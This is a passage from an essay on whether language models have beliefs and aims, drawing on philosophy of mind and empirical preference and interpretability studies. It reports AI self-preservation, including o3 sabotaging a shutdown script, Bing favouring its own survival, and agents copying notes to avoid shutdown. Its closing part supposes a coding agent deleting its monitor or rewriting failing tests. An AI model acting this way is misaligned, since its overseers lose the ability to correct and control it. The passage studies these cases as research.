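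"It predicts the next fragment" is also a poor rival explanation because it fits whatever the model produces. Superficial pattern matching is the serious rival because we can test it. For example, psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand that others can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it keeps track of what people believe, it should also pass other tests of this ability. If it passes by matching superficial patterns in its training data, it should fail when someone rewords the story. A model could be doing either while predicting the next fragment, so that description doesn't help us predict which result we will get.

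List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies premise 2 more strictly than Dennett did. He argues that we should view a system as an agent that makes choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He doesn't count thermostats or, more surprisingly, chess computers as such agents. We can describe a chess computer as a device with a rule that assigns one next position to each board position, without mentioning choices or goals.

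This works for the thermostat, whose rule fits in a sentence. The chess computer's rule has to pick out the move that scores highest by the program's own measure of success, so using it to predict a move takes the same work as asking what the program is trying to achieve. List concedes in a note that this description may not really get rid of choice. Judged by predictive success, the description is no better than attributing an aim, because it is much the same model in other words.

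### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that satisfies the first two premises but doesn't think. Its programmers start with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies are always sensible. They might decide what is sensible by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the person, it repeats this with the conversations that match everything said so far.

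The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody else thought of each reply beforehand. He extended the example to a robot. If the robot's senses have limited resolution, it can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable action for every sequence of inputs.

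Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and a machine without thought presumably has no beliefs or desires either. Yet we would predict Block's machine best by asking what Aunt Bertha knows and wants, because searching its table would take vastly more work. If premise 3 is true, the machine has beliefs and desires after all.

Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, although their minds process information quite differently from ours. He said it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as using a lookup table.

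Dennett did not take such examples seriously, because the machine, though logically possible, could never exist. He compared them to asking whether a cow's calf would be a shark if it were atom-for-atom identical to a shark, a question any biologist would take for a joke. A rough calculation supports his claim that the machine could never exist. Suppose the person types only 30 sentences in the hour and chooses each from a list of 1,000. The conversation can then go in 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different ways, and the machine needs a reply for each. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

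But an impossible machine can still refute a definition. If we can coherently describe something that shows the whole pattern without having any beliefs, then having beliefs isn't the same as showing the pattern. Dennett avoided this conclusion only by denying that a good account of belief must cover every case we can imagine. His reply works better as a claim about real machines, since any real machine that copes with such a variety of situations must be working out its responses in some other way.

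Small tables do exist, however, and a model that has memorised the answers to a published test behaves like Block's machine on that test. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that companies seldom disclose their training data, so researchers can rarely check for memorisation directly and write new questions instead. Changing only the names in an old question may not be enough to rule it out. The more varied the new questions are, the larger the table would have to be, and the less likely the model is to be using one.

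### A body controlled from elsewhere

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a related example in 1983. A body looks and behaves like a person, but its skull contains only a radio link to a computer on Mars, which controls every movement. The computer holds an enormous list of what a typical human would do, given each possible history and each new stimulus. We could predict the body's behaviour as well as we predict our neighbours', but it seems wrong to say that it wants or believes anything.

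Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978) suggests a reply. Its hero still has beliefs and desires, although his brain is in a vat and controls his body by radio. On this view, it doesn't matter where the control takes place, as long as we attribute the beliefs to the whole system and not to the body alone. This answers the objection about the distance to Mars but not the one about the list, which raises the same problem as Block's table.

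Block discusses a simpler case, a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio gives sensible replies to whatever we say, but the person thinks of them after hearing our questions. Here predictive success may correctly reveal an aim without showing whose it is. If a delivery robot keeps finding its way round blocked streets, we may be right that something is trying to reach the customer, but it could be a remote operator. We could find out by cutting the connection and seeing whether the robot still looks for a way through.

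### Original and as-if aboutness

John Searle's objection concerns what it takes for a state to be about something. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argued that the man understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

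Searle later distinguished original from as-if intentionality. A thirsty person has a desire that is really about water, whereas calling a lawn thirsty means only that it is in some ways as if the lawn wanted water. Searle objected that if as-if desires were enough for having real ones, water running downhill would want to reach the bottom. Since as-if desires also let us predict behaviour, he thought that successful prediction could not show that a system has original ones.

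Dennett did not mind such examples. In *True Believers* he mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Premise 2 excludes both lightning and the stream, because physics predicts them at least as well without assuming they want anything. Dennett objected that the Chinese room persuades us only because we imagine too simple a case. A program that could hold a real conversation would need a great deal of knowledge about the world, and what seems obvious about a man shuffling symbols may not be true of such a system as a whole.

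Dennett also gave an account of how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another. We might call one of a thermostat's states the belief that the room is too cold. If we attached the same device to a water tank or a train, that state would instead concern the water level or the train's speed. But we could also give the thermostat eyes that recognise shivering people, ears so that we can tell it how cold we are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. We could even have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It would then be almost impossible to use for anything but heating, and we would have little choice about how to interpret its states. Dennett saw no "magic moment" in this process at which the thermostat begins to represent the world.

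His example shows that a state's content can become more definite as a machine gains more connections to the world. It would not persuade Searle, who could say that the improved thermostat only behaves more elaborately as if it had beliefs. Searle holds that genuine intentionality requires consciousness. If he is right, predictive success cannot establish that a machine has desires, and we would first have to find out whether it is conscious.

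### Why the predictions come true

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Dennett that we predict one another remarkably well, but thought this success needed an explanation. His own was that beliefs and desires are distinct structures in the brain that cause what we do. In a passage quoted by Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, he saw no reason to suppose that our success is "obtained by cheating". According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Fodor required three things of beliefs and desires:

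- They have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied.
- They have causal powers.
- The generalisations we make about them in everyday life are largely true, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

For Fodor, then, the behaviour is evidence of the internal states but doesn't constitute them. Dennett had already argued in *True Believers* that people who find this kind of theory obviously true are confusing two claims. The first, which he regarded as beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thought some version of the second would probably turn out to be true, because the brain is finite but can learn an almost unlimited variety of things, and language was the only system of representation we knew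 of with that power. But this argument amounted to asking "what else could it be?", and he warned against treating its conclusion as certain.

Neural networks seem to support the warning, since they produce an unlimited variety of sentences although nobody built sentence-like beliefs into them. Such states may still have formed in training. List cites 2023 research that found individual neurons in language models reliably encoding positions in space and time. This is evidence for internal states with content, but these states are closer to beliefs than to desires because they record where things are.

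Some language-model agents meet Fodor's conditions more obviously. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are agents built around a language model. Each has a file of English sentences recording its goals and observations. The surrounding program selects relevant sentences and passes them to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there and included their suggestions in its plans.

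The sentence about the party has content and affects what the agent does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has desires by Fodor's standard as well as by Dennett's. A critic could object that the sentence affects the agent's behavior only because a language model processes it. A recipe on a kitchen wall also has content and affects what happens in the kitchen, but only the cook wants to make soup. If the model doesn't understand the sentence, it is doubtful that the sentence expresses a desire of the agent's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest for readers who already accept that the model understands the sentence.

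Other representationalists set stricter conditions for belief. Shevlin describes a theory on which people acquire beliefs automatically, hold them more strongly with repetition and feel uncomfortable when they encounter contrary evidence. Language models almost certainly don't have beliefs of this kind. But the theory was meant to describe human beliefs, and it may include features that other kinds of believers don't need.

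### Useful fictions and evidence

Critics have often accused Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs and desires are only tools for prediction and correspond to nothing in the world. The charge is understandable, because Nozick's Martian example seemed to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. He also argued that even they would need the notions of belief and desire, because a Martian who makes a bet with a human treats both the human and himself as having an opinion and wanting to win.

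This answers the objection that beliefs depend on the observer, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks a desire must cause behaviour rather than just be a pattern in it. List offers them a compromise by treating the success of an explanation as evidence of agency rather than as the definition of agency. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't define gravity as a good explanation.

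List also requires an agent's goals to make a difference to its actions. If the agent lacked the goal, it would act differently, and if it had the goal in other similar circumstances, it would act the same way. Investigators can test this by changing a goal and nothing else. If someone deleted the sentence about the party from the Smallville agent's file and the agent stopped inviting people, that would be evidence that the goal had caused the invitations. If the agent kept inviting them, the cause would have to be something else.

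### What this means for language models

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we should attribute beliefs and desires to language models by default, and withdraw the attributions if we find good reason to. They compare a model to a pen-pal we have never met. After years of letters we would assume the pen-pal had a mind, and they think it arbitrary to refuse a machine the same treatment just because it is a machine. They limit this argument to undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about consciousness.

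They also respond to the worry that Fodor's conditions might not fully capture human belief. Even then, they say, a model that meets the conditions has a simpler state that is still mental, which they call F-belief. The term is useful for stating exactly what is being claimed, but it works less well as a reply to Searle, who would deny that meeting the conditions makes a state mental at all.

Their default also relies partly on people's tendency to attribute minds to these systems, which is very strong. Block recalls a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. The program had only about two hundred lines of code, yet the programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Grzankowski and his co-authors accept that such attributions were mistaken, so the reliability of their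 default depends on how well we search for reasons against it.

Shevlin distinguishes three ways of thinking about these systems. We can see them as mindless machines, in which case talk of what they believe is both false and inappropriate. We can see them as playing roles, and use such talk to predict them as we would the characters in a novel, without taking it literally. Or we can see them as minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

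The role-play view explains some strange behaviour well. When Anthropic let a copy of its model Claude run a small shop in its offices, the model told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It is easier to treat this as slipping into the role of a human shopkeeper than as a belief about its clothes. But Shevlin points out that a role normally has an actor, whose real intentions explain what the character does. If nothing behind the role has beliefs or aims, it is hard to explain how an agent can consistently take in new information, use tools and cooperate with others.

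Shevlin favours minimal agents. He argues that some mental words apply only if a certain mechanism is at work. People who report having no mental images can still judge correctly whether two shapes match when rotated, and we say they do it without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Other words depend less on the mechanism. English speakers don't say that submarines swim, but they do say that aeroplanes fly, although aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Shevlin thinks belief and desire are more like flying. Even if aliens had no emotions or sensations like ours, we could hardly make sense of their civilisation without supposing that they believed and wanted things.

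A critic can accept most of this and still doubt that language models want anything. We infer from people's behaviour that they have beliefs because nothing else seems to explain it. But language models might sound like believers only because they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who did have beliefs and desires. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, one as White and the other as Black, and repeats each one's moves against the other. He appears to be a genius, but anyone who predicts his moves by assuming he plans to win is really predicting the grandmasters' moves. On this view, a language model resembles Jones, with millions of authors in place of the two grandmasters.

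This objection is powerful because it doesn't depend on a machine that could never exist or on a theory of consciousness. It is more convincing about what models say of themselves than about what agents do, and Shevlin uses a similar argument to question models' reports of feelings. Block himself allowed that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even if its designers had given it those methods. People also learn from what others have written. An agent that gets round an obstacle no author ever described isn't copying anyone, and training by reward can teach it behaviour that isn't in the text. So the critic should doubt less as an agent succeeds in cases further from anything it could have copied. Even then, a representationalist can ask whether the states behind that success are really desires.

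### Using the criterion without premise 3

Someone who rejects premise 3 can still use predictive success to decide when to speak of a machine's aims, because premises 1 and 2 are enough to justify the prediction. An engineer might expect a coding agent to rewrite a failing test because it aims to get the test to pass. She needs this attribution to predict better than its rivals when the circumstances change, but she doesn't need a theory of desire. If she follows List, she can also treat the attribution's success as evidence that the agent has an internal state corresponding to the aim, and look for that state.

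Interpretationists and their critics will also usually withdraw an attribution in the same cases. Suppose the engineer discovers a rule in the surrounding program that replaces any test that has failed twice. A critic would conclude that the agent never wanted the test to pass. An interpretationist would agree, because the rule is simpler than the attributed aim and predicts the behaviour better. They would disagree only if the mechanism seemed incapable of wanting anything but gave no easier way to predict the machine, as with Block's table.

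Their disagreement matters more for conclusions that aren't predictions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing, partly because on one popular theory someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. On that theory, the Smallville agent might be better off if its party took place, but only if it really desires the party in whatever sense the theory requires. An engineer can predict that the agent will send out invitations without accepting that a cancelled party would be bad for it.

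## How well attributions of aims predict language models

To predict a language model from its aims, we first have to decide what has the aims. With people this question hardly comes up, because each person has one body and one continuous memory. A language model offers at least four candidates:

- the trained weights, the numerical values that training leaves behind and that every copy of the model shares
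- one run, meaning a single conversation or task with all the text it has built up so far
- the character that the model plays in that run, such as a helpful assistant
- a group of runs that work together, as when several agents divide up a task

Suppose an agent sorting a company's invoices reads that its server will shut down in ten minutes, then copies its notes to another machine. If an engineer concludes that the agent wants to preserve itself, what she should expect it to do next depends on what she means by "itself".

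| The aim belongs to | What the agent should try to save | What it should do in a changed case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The file of weights | Let its notes go if the weights are safe elsewhere |
| This run | Its notes and the running process | Copy the notes even if a thousand other runs will continue |
| The character | Whatever such a character would value | Stop copying if the prompt describes a character who doesn't mind ending |
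| A group of runs | The work they share | Let its own run end once another run has the notes |

The agent may also just be trying to sort the invoices, with no aim of preserving anything. In that case, it should leave its notes behind once the job is finished.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a similar list of things that a chatbot playing a character in fear of its life might try to save: particular server racks, the process that serves all its current users, the copy talking to one user, or a saved state that somebody could restart later. Groups also matter in practice, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a single attack in July 2026.

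### Playing a character

Shanahan and his co-authors attribute apparent aims to the character a model plays. A model that has learned only to continue text becomes a chatbot when developers put a short script before the conversation, describing an exchange between a user and a helpful assistant. The model then writes what such an assistant would probably say next. The conversation adds to the script, so a user can lead the model into a different role, on purpose or by accident. The training text contains many rejected lovers and many fictional computers that turn on people to save themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On the role-play account, only the character wanted to survive, and there was nothing behind it that had wants of its own.

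Unlike a human actor, who knows the part in advance, a language model may not have settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot might say "a piano", but if the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person who had thought of a piano would say "a piano" both times. Treating the chatbot as having had a piano in mind fails here because the run contained no record of a choice. Shanahan's group notes that this is easy to change by letting the model write the object down in hidden text. Models that write a chain of thought can do this, and as long as that text stays in the run, we can expect the same answer every time.

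The same method can separate three kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary a lot each time the user regenerates it. If it is playing an honest character with out-of-date information, its answer will stay the same. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as champions. If it is playing a deceiver, its answer may also stay the same within one conversation, but it should change with what the listener knows. Shanahan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To deceive both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a user who played both buyers in turn could detect the deception.

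Saying that a model is only playing a role is therefore compatible with attributing an aim. On this view, the aim belongs to the character and will change when the cues for the character change. The role-playing doesn't reduce any harm the character does, since a victim of fraud loses the same money either way.

This account by Shanahan and his co-authors mainly describes models that had not yet been trained by reward. They expected that such training might make it harder to distinguish the model from its characters. If developers reward one character in millions of attempts, its aims may appear under almost any prompt, and we might as well attribute them to the weights. It is also hard to infer from a model's behaviour in a role how it will behave outside that role. Smith and colleagues observe that researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional scenario that encourages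 deception. They think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive anyone or following an instruction to act.

### Coherent preferences

If a model shows the same preferences across separate runs, we have a reason to attribute those preferences to its weights. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, so that a habit of answering A would cancel out.

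They then fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with a variance σ²(*x*), which gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. If the average for *x* is one unit higher than for *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

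Utilities can fit a set of choices well only if the choices are consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a painting, the painting to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot, no set of utilities can reproduce its choices. Random choices would produce such a circle in a quarter of all trios, but in the largest models the probability of one was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. When a question offered a gamble, larger models valued it at close to the average value of its possible results, which is the standard rule in decision theory.

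Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny favoring any nationality if asked directly.

The answers came from independent runs, so no model could have kept them consistent by remembering its earlier answers. This is good evidence for something stable in the weights, at least when a model answers this type of question in its usual character. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do, because Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences. They also asked some open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but predictions from the utilities were still wrong in more than a third of cases.

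### Changing the statements and the questions

Preferences that are consistent across a fixed list may not extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by varying how attractive the statements were. To take an invented example, a model that prefers a country relaxing its censorship to a city opening a museum should also prefer the country ending its censorship altogether to the museum. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika's statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the models chose the more attractive versions at least as often as the less attractive ones.

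Across 16 combinations of model and setting, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversal. The highest share, 80.1%, came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the more attractive one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell the versions apart.

This test is strict, because a single small dip makes the whole sequence fail. The models did much better on a looser test, in which Ajayi and colleagues used the strength of each version to predict choices they had held back. Given one case where a model chose the statement and one where it didn't, their predictions ranked the two correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the versions. "This model values free speech" may therefore predict which way the model's choices will shift, but it predicts any single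 choice much less reliably.

Reasoning made the models more consistent. In GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related OpenAI models, it raised the share of sequences without a reversal from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size was a poor predictor of consistency. Without reasoning, the full GPT-5.4 had no reversal in 41.3% of sequences, compared with 54.1% for the smaller Mini. This doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale, but the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. Consistency also varied greatly by subject. Among models that reasoned, 89% of the sequences about saving lives and species had no reversal, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom.

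The way a question is asked can create a preference as well as measure one. *Utility Engineering* didn't let models answer that they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a model's answers about which countries it preferred, with and without a neutral option. When the model had to take a side, its answers produced a ranking of countries. The paper attributes such rankings largely to how the question was asked.

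Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that agreement between the two depends heavily on which questions allow neutral answers. Allowing them on the general questions filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones agreed much better with the model's forced choices in scenarios. When the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models often answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A preference that disappears when a model can decline to choose probably predicts little in ordinary use, where models can usually decline.

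### From choosing to working

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for something they want, as people usually do. They repeated Mazeika's procedure with seven models, asking about countries, religions, animals and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises. If the preferences worked as incentives, the judges should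 have favoured the entries written for the preferred outcomes.

The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of wins for the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
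| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work compared with no stakes. An appeal for effort did improve the same kind of work, so the models weren't already doing their best. Letting them reason before writing an essay didn't help either.

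Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models as similar preferences would motivate an animal. However, the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Promises of harmful outcomes did worsen their work, but training to avoid harmful requests could have this effect even if the models didn't believe the harm would happen. Researchers could check by first teaching the models that the sponsor is real, much as Højmark and colleagues taught models what graders want. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

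Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses economic games to test whether preferences fitted to a model's answers predict its choices in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions differed from the results most consistently on the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

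### What people expect of a model

Most users predict what a model will do by generalising from a few answers they have seen, as they would with a new colleague, rather than by fitting a utility function. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way about a model's ability. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements across 79 types of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate. When they did, their judgements were regular enough for a computer model to predict.

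These expectations affect how useful a model is, because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues write its performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of questions of type *x* that people give to model *f*, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she divides her questions equally among them, it gets two thirds right. The first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic, gets everything right although it can do less.

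In one study, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them when mistakes mattered a lot, because people overestimated what else those models could do. Those models are now obsolete, and the finding concerns ability rather than aims. But someone who sees a model refuse to lie in conversation may overgeneralize in the same way when she expects it to report honestly on its own programming work.

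More recent evidence suggests that human patterns can predict the direction of a model's behaviour without predicting its strength. People are more willing to pay for a premium product when buying for pleasure than for a practical purpose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports the same tendency in every model it covers. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%. Paying with a gift card rather than a checking account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes affect people substantially.

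### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that in 79 of 100 runs OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a script that would shut it down while it was working through some simple maths problems. Many people took this as evidence of self-preservation. When the instructions also told the model to allow itself to be shut down, the rate fell to 7 in 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then changed the instructions to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage disappeared in o3, the related o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

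The rival explanation is that the models were trying to finish the problems and hadn't understood that shutdown came first. It predicts the fall in the rates without further assumptions. Self-preservation fits the fall only if we also assume that the models wanted to survive but wanted to obey clear instructions more. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when a model that only wanted to finish would have no reason to interfere.

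Unclear instructions can't explain every case, because Palisade later reported that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. This doesn't show that the models wanted to survive, since a model aiming to finish its task would do the same.

Models' statements about survival don't settle the matter either. Shanahan and his co-authors cite research in which some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, but they still attribute that desire to a character. If they are right, removing anything from the prompt that resembles a story about a threatened computer should reduce the behaviour, whereas behaviour that comes from an aim in the weights should persist.

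### Evidence from inside the model

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) asks whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It treats this as two questions: whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They answer yes to the first question. One of their examples is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers left one of the four opening moves out of the training, the model still played equally well after that move, so it hadn't just memorised games.

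Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. Coding agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, and change it when a test fails, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that each session normally starts without memories of the last, and that training may produce only shallow tendencies that a different prompt can override.

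It hardly matters for prediction who set the goal, since we can predict an employee's actions from a task her manager gave her. The model's lack of memory between runs is a reason to attribute the aim to a single run. The instability caused by prompts is a more serious problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard such instability as potentially the greatest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to these models.

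They suggest two replies. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a session playing chess has the aim of winning and no aims about the poem another session is writing. This keeps the attributions but narrows them, since learning the aims of the chess session tells us little about those of the poetry session. The other is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. That would predict much more if it were true, but like the claim that an assistant wants to help, it predicts little until somebody specifies beforehand what would please the user.

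Goldstein and Levinstein think people who require internal states for belief and desire have the easier task, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model, while the evidence from its behaviour is more limited. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that access to the internals isn't enough. Researchers commonly list the features of a belief, such as being usually accurate, fitting with other beliefs, applying across subjects and guiding what the system does. They then look for an internal state with those features. Friedman and Duede object that states other than beliefs may have them too.

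The main example is acceptance, a notion from Bratman. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan everything around that, without believing it. Like a belief, her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions. But it depends on the practical situation, and she may drop it when she leaves the courtroom. A belief should stay the same across situations and change with the evidence. To tell which of the two a model has, we need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what it does. A probe that labels sentences true or false in one data set isn't enough to distinguish them.

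Probes can also detect the wrong feature. Researchers trained a probe on only affirmative sentences to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true, and it failed when other researchers tested it on negated sentences. It had apparently learned to detect something that accompanied truth in the affirmative sentences, much as the end of the level accompanied the coin in CoinRun.

When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, researchers found internal features for the word it planned to end on and for another word that would have rhymed. Bratman's account of intention requires commitment, and the philosopher Williams took the second word's influence as a sign that the model wasn't committed to the first. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend to do something often keep a backup plan in mind and carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the backup open. We can't tell from the features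 alone whether the model was uncommitted or just had a backup. We would have to see what the model did when the first word became unusable, or when someone offered it a slightly better one.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour and vary four things: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the text that has built up in the run. They recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. An attribution based on a fresh conversation may therefore no longer hold by the end of a long one.

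Friedman and Duede are right that a researcher needs behavioural evidence to work out what an internal state is for. A label such as "believes nobody is watching" means little until researchers show that changing that state changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts. But behaviour can also mislead, as they acknowledge, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Examining the model's internal states can then suggest which situations to try next, especially where the internal and behavioural evidence disagree, as they did for the CoinRun agent.

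### When to rely on an attribution

Attributions of aims have predicted best when the new situation called for the same kind of behaviour as the old ones. Utilities fitted to models' choices predicted more than 90% of further choices but did not measurably predict effort. Predicting how an agent will work therefore requires observing it at work. Separate tests are needed in a language model for each inference that comes naturally with people, such as that someone who prefers something will strive for it, or that someone who solves a hard problem will solve an easy one.

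Attributions have also predicted well when the aim came from a clear instruction, as with the appeals for effort and the explicit priority for shutdown. In simple cases, the attribution predicts little beyond what follows from the rule that the model does what it is told. It adds more when an agent meets an obstacle that the instructions don't mention, because the aim then suggests which workarounds the agent will try.

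Attributions of aims to language models have failed when the question forced a choice, when a small change in a statement or instruction altered the answer, and when people expected human patterns to hold in detail. The aims may also shift during a long run as text builds up. Anyone attributing an aim should therefore specify what has it and the range of prompts, tools and run lengths used to test the attribution.

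Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds and needs to know whether it aims to protect customers' data. In 200 paired questions, the agent says it would rather protect data than finish quickly. From these answers, the shop can predict how the agent will answer the next such question. To predict what the agent will do, the shop should have it process refunds where protecting the data takes extra time and the instructions don't mention privacy, and should vary the customers, the tools and the length of the run.

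If the agent leaks nothing in 100 such runs, the attribution has passed a good test. But an agent that leaks in 3% of runs would still complete 100 without a leak about one time in twenty. Over 10,000 refunds, that rate would mean about 300 leaks, so the shop has reason to limit which records the agent can open even if it is fairly sure of the agent's aims.

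## How investigators establish what a machine was aiming at

After an accident, investigators usually know what a machine did and have to work out why. Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that requires a person to approve deletions will probably prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape the monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and its developers need stronger and more expensive protection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay, gives this example and calls this kind of investigation model forensics.

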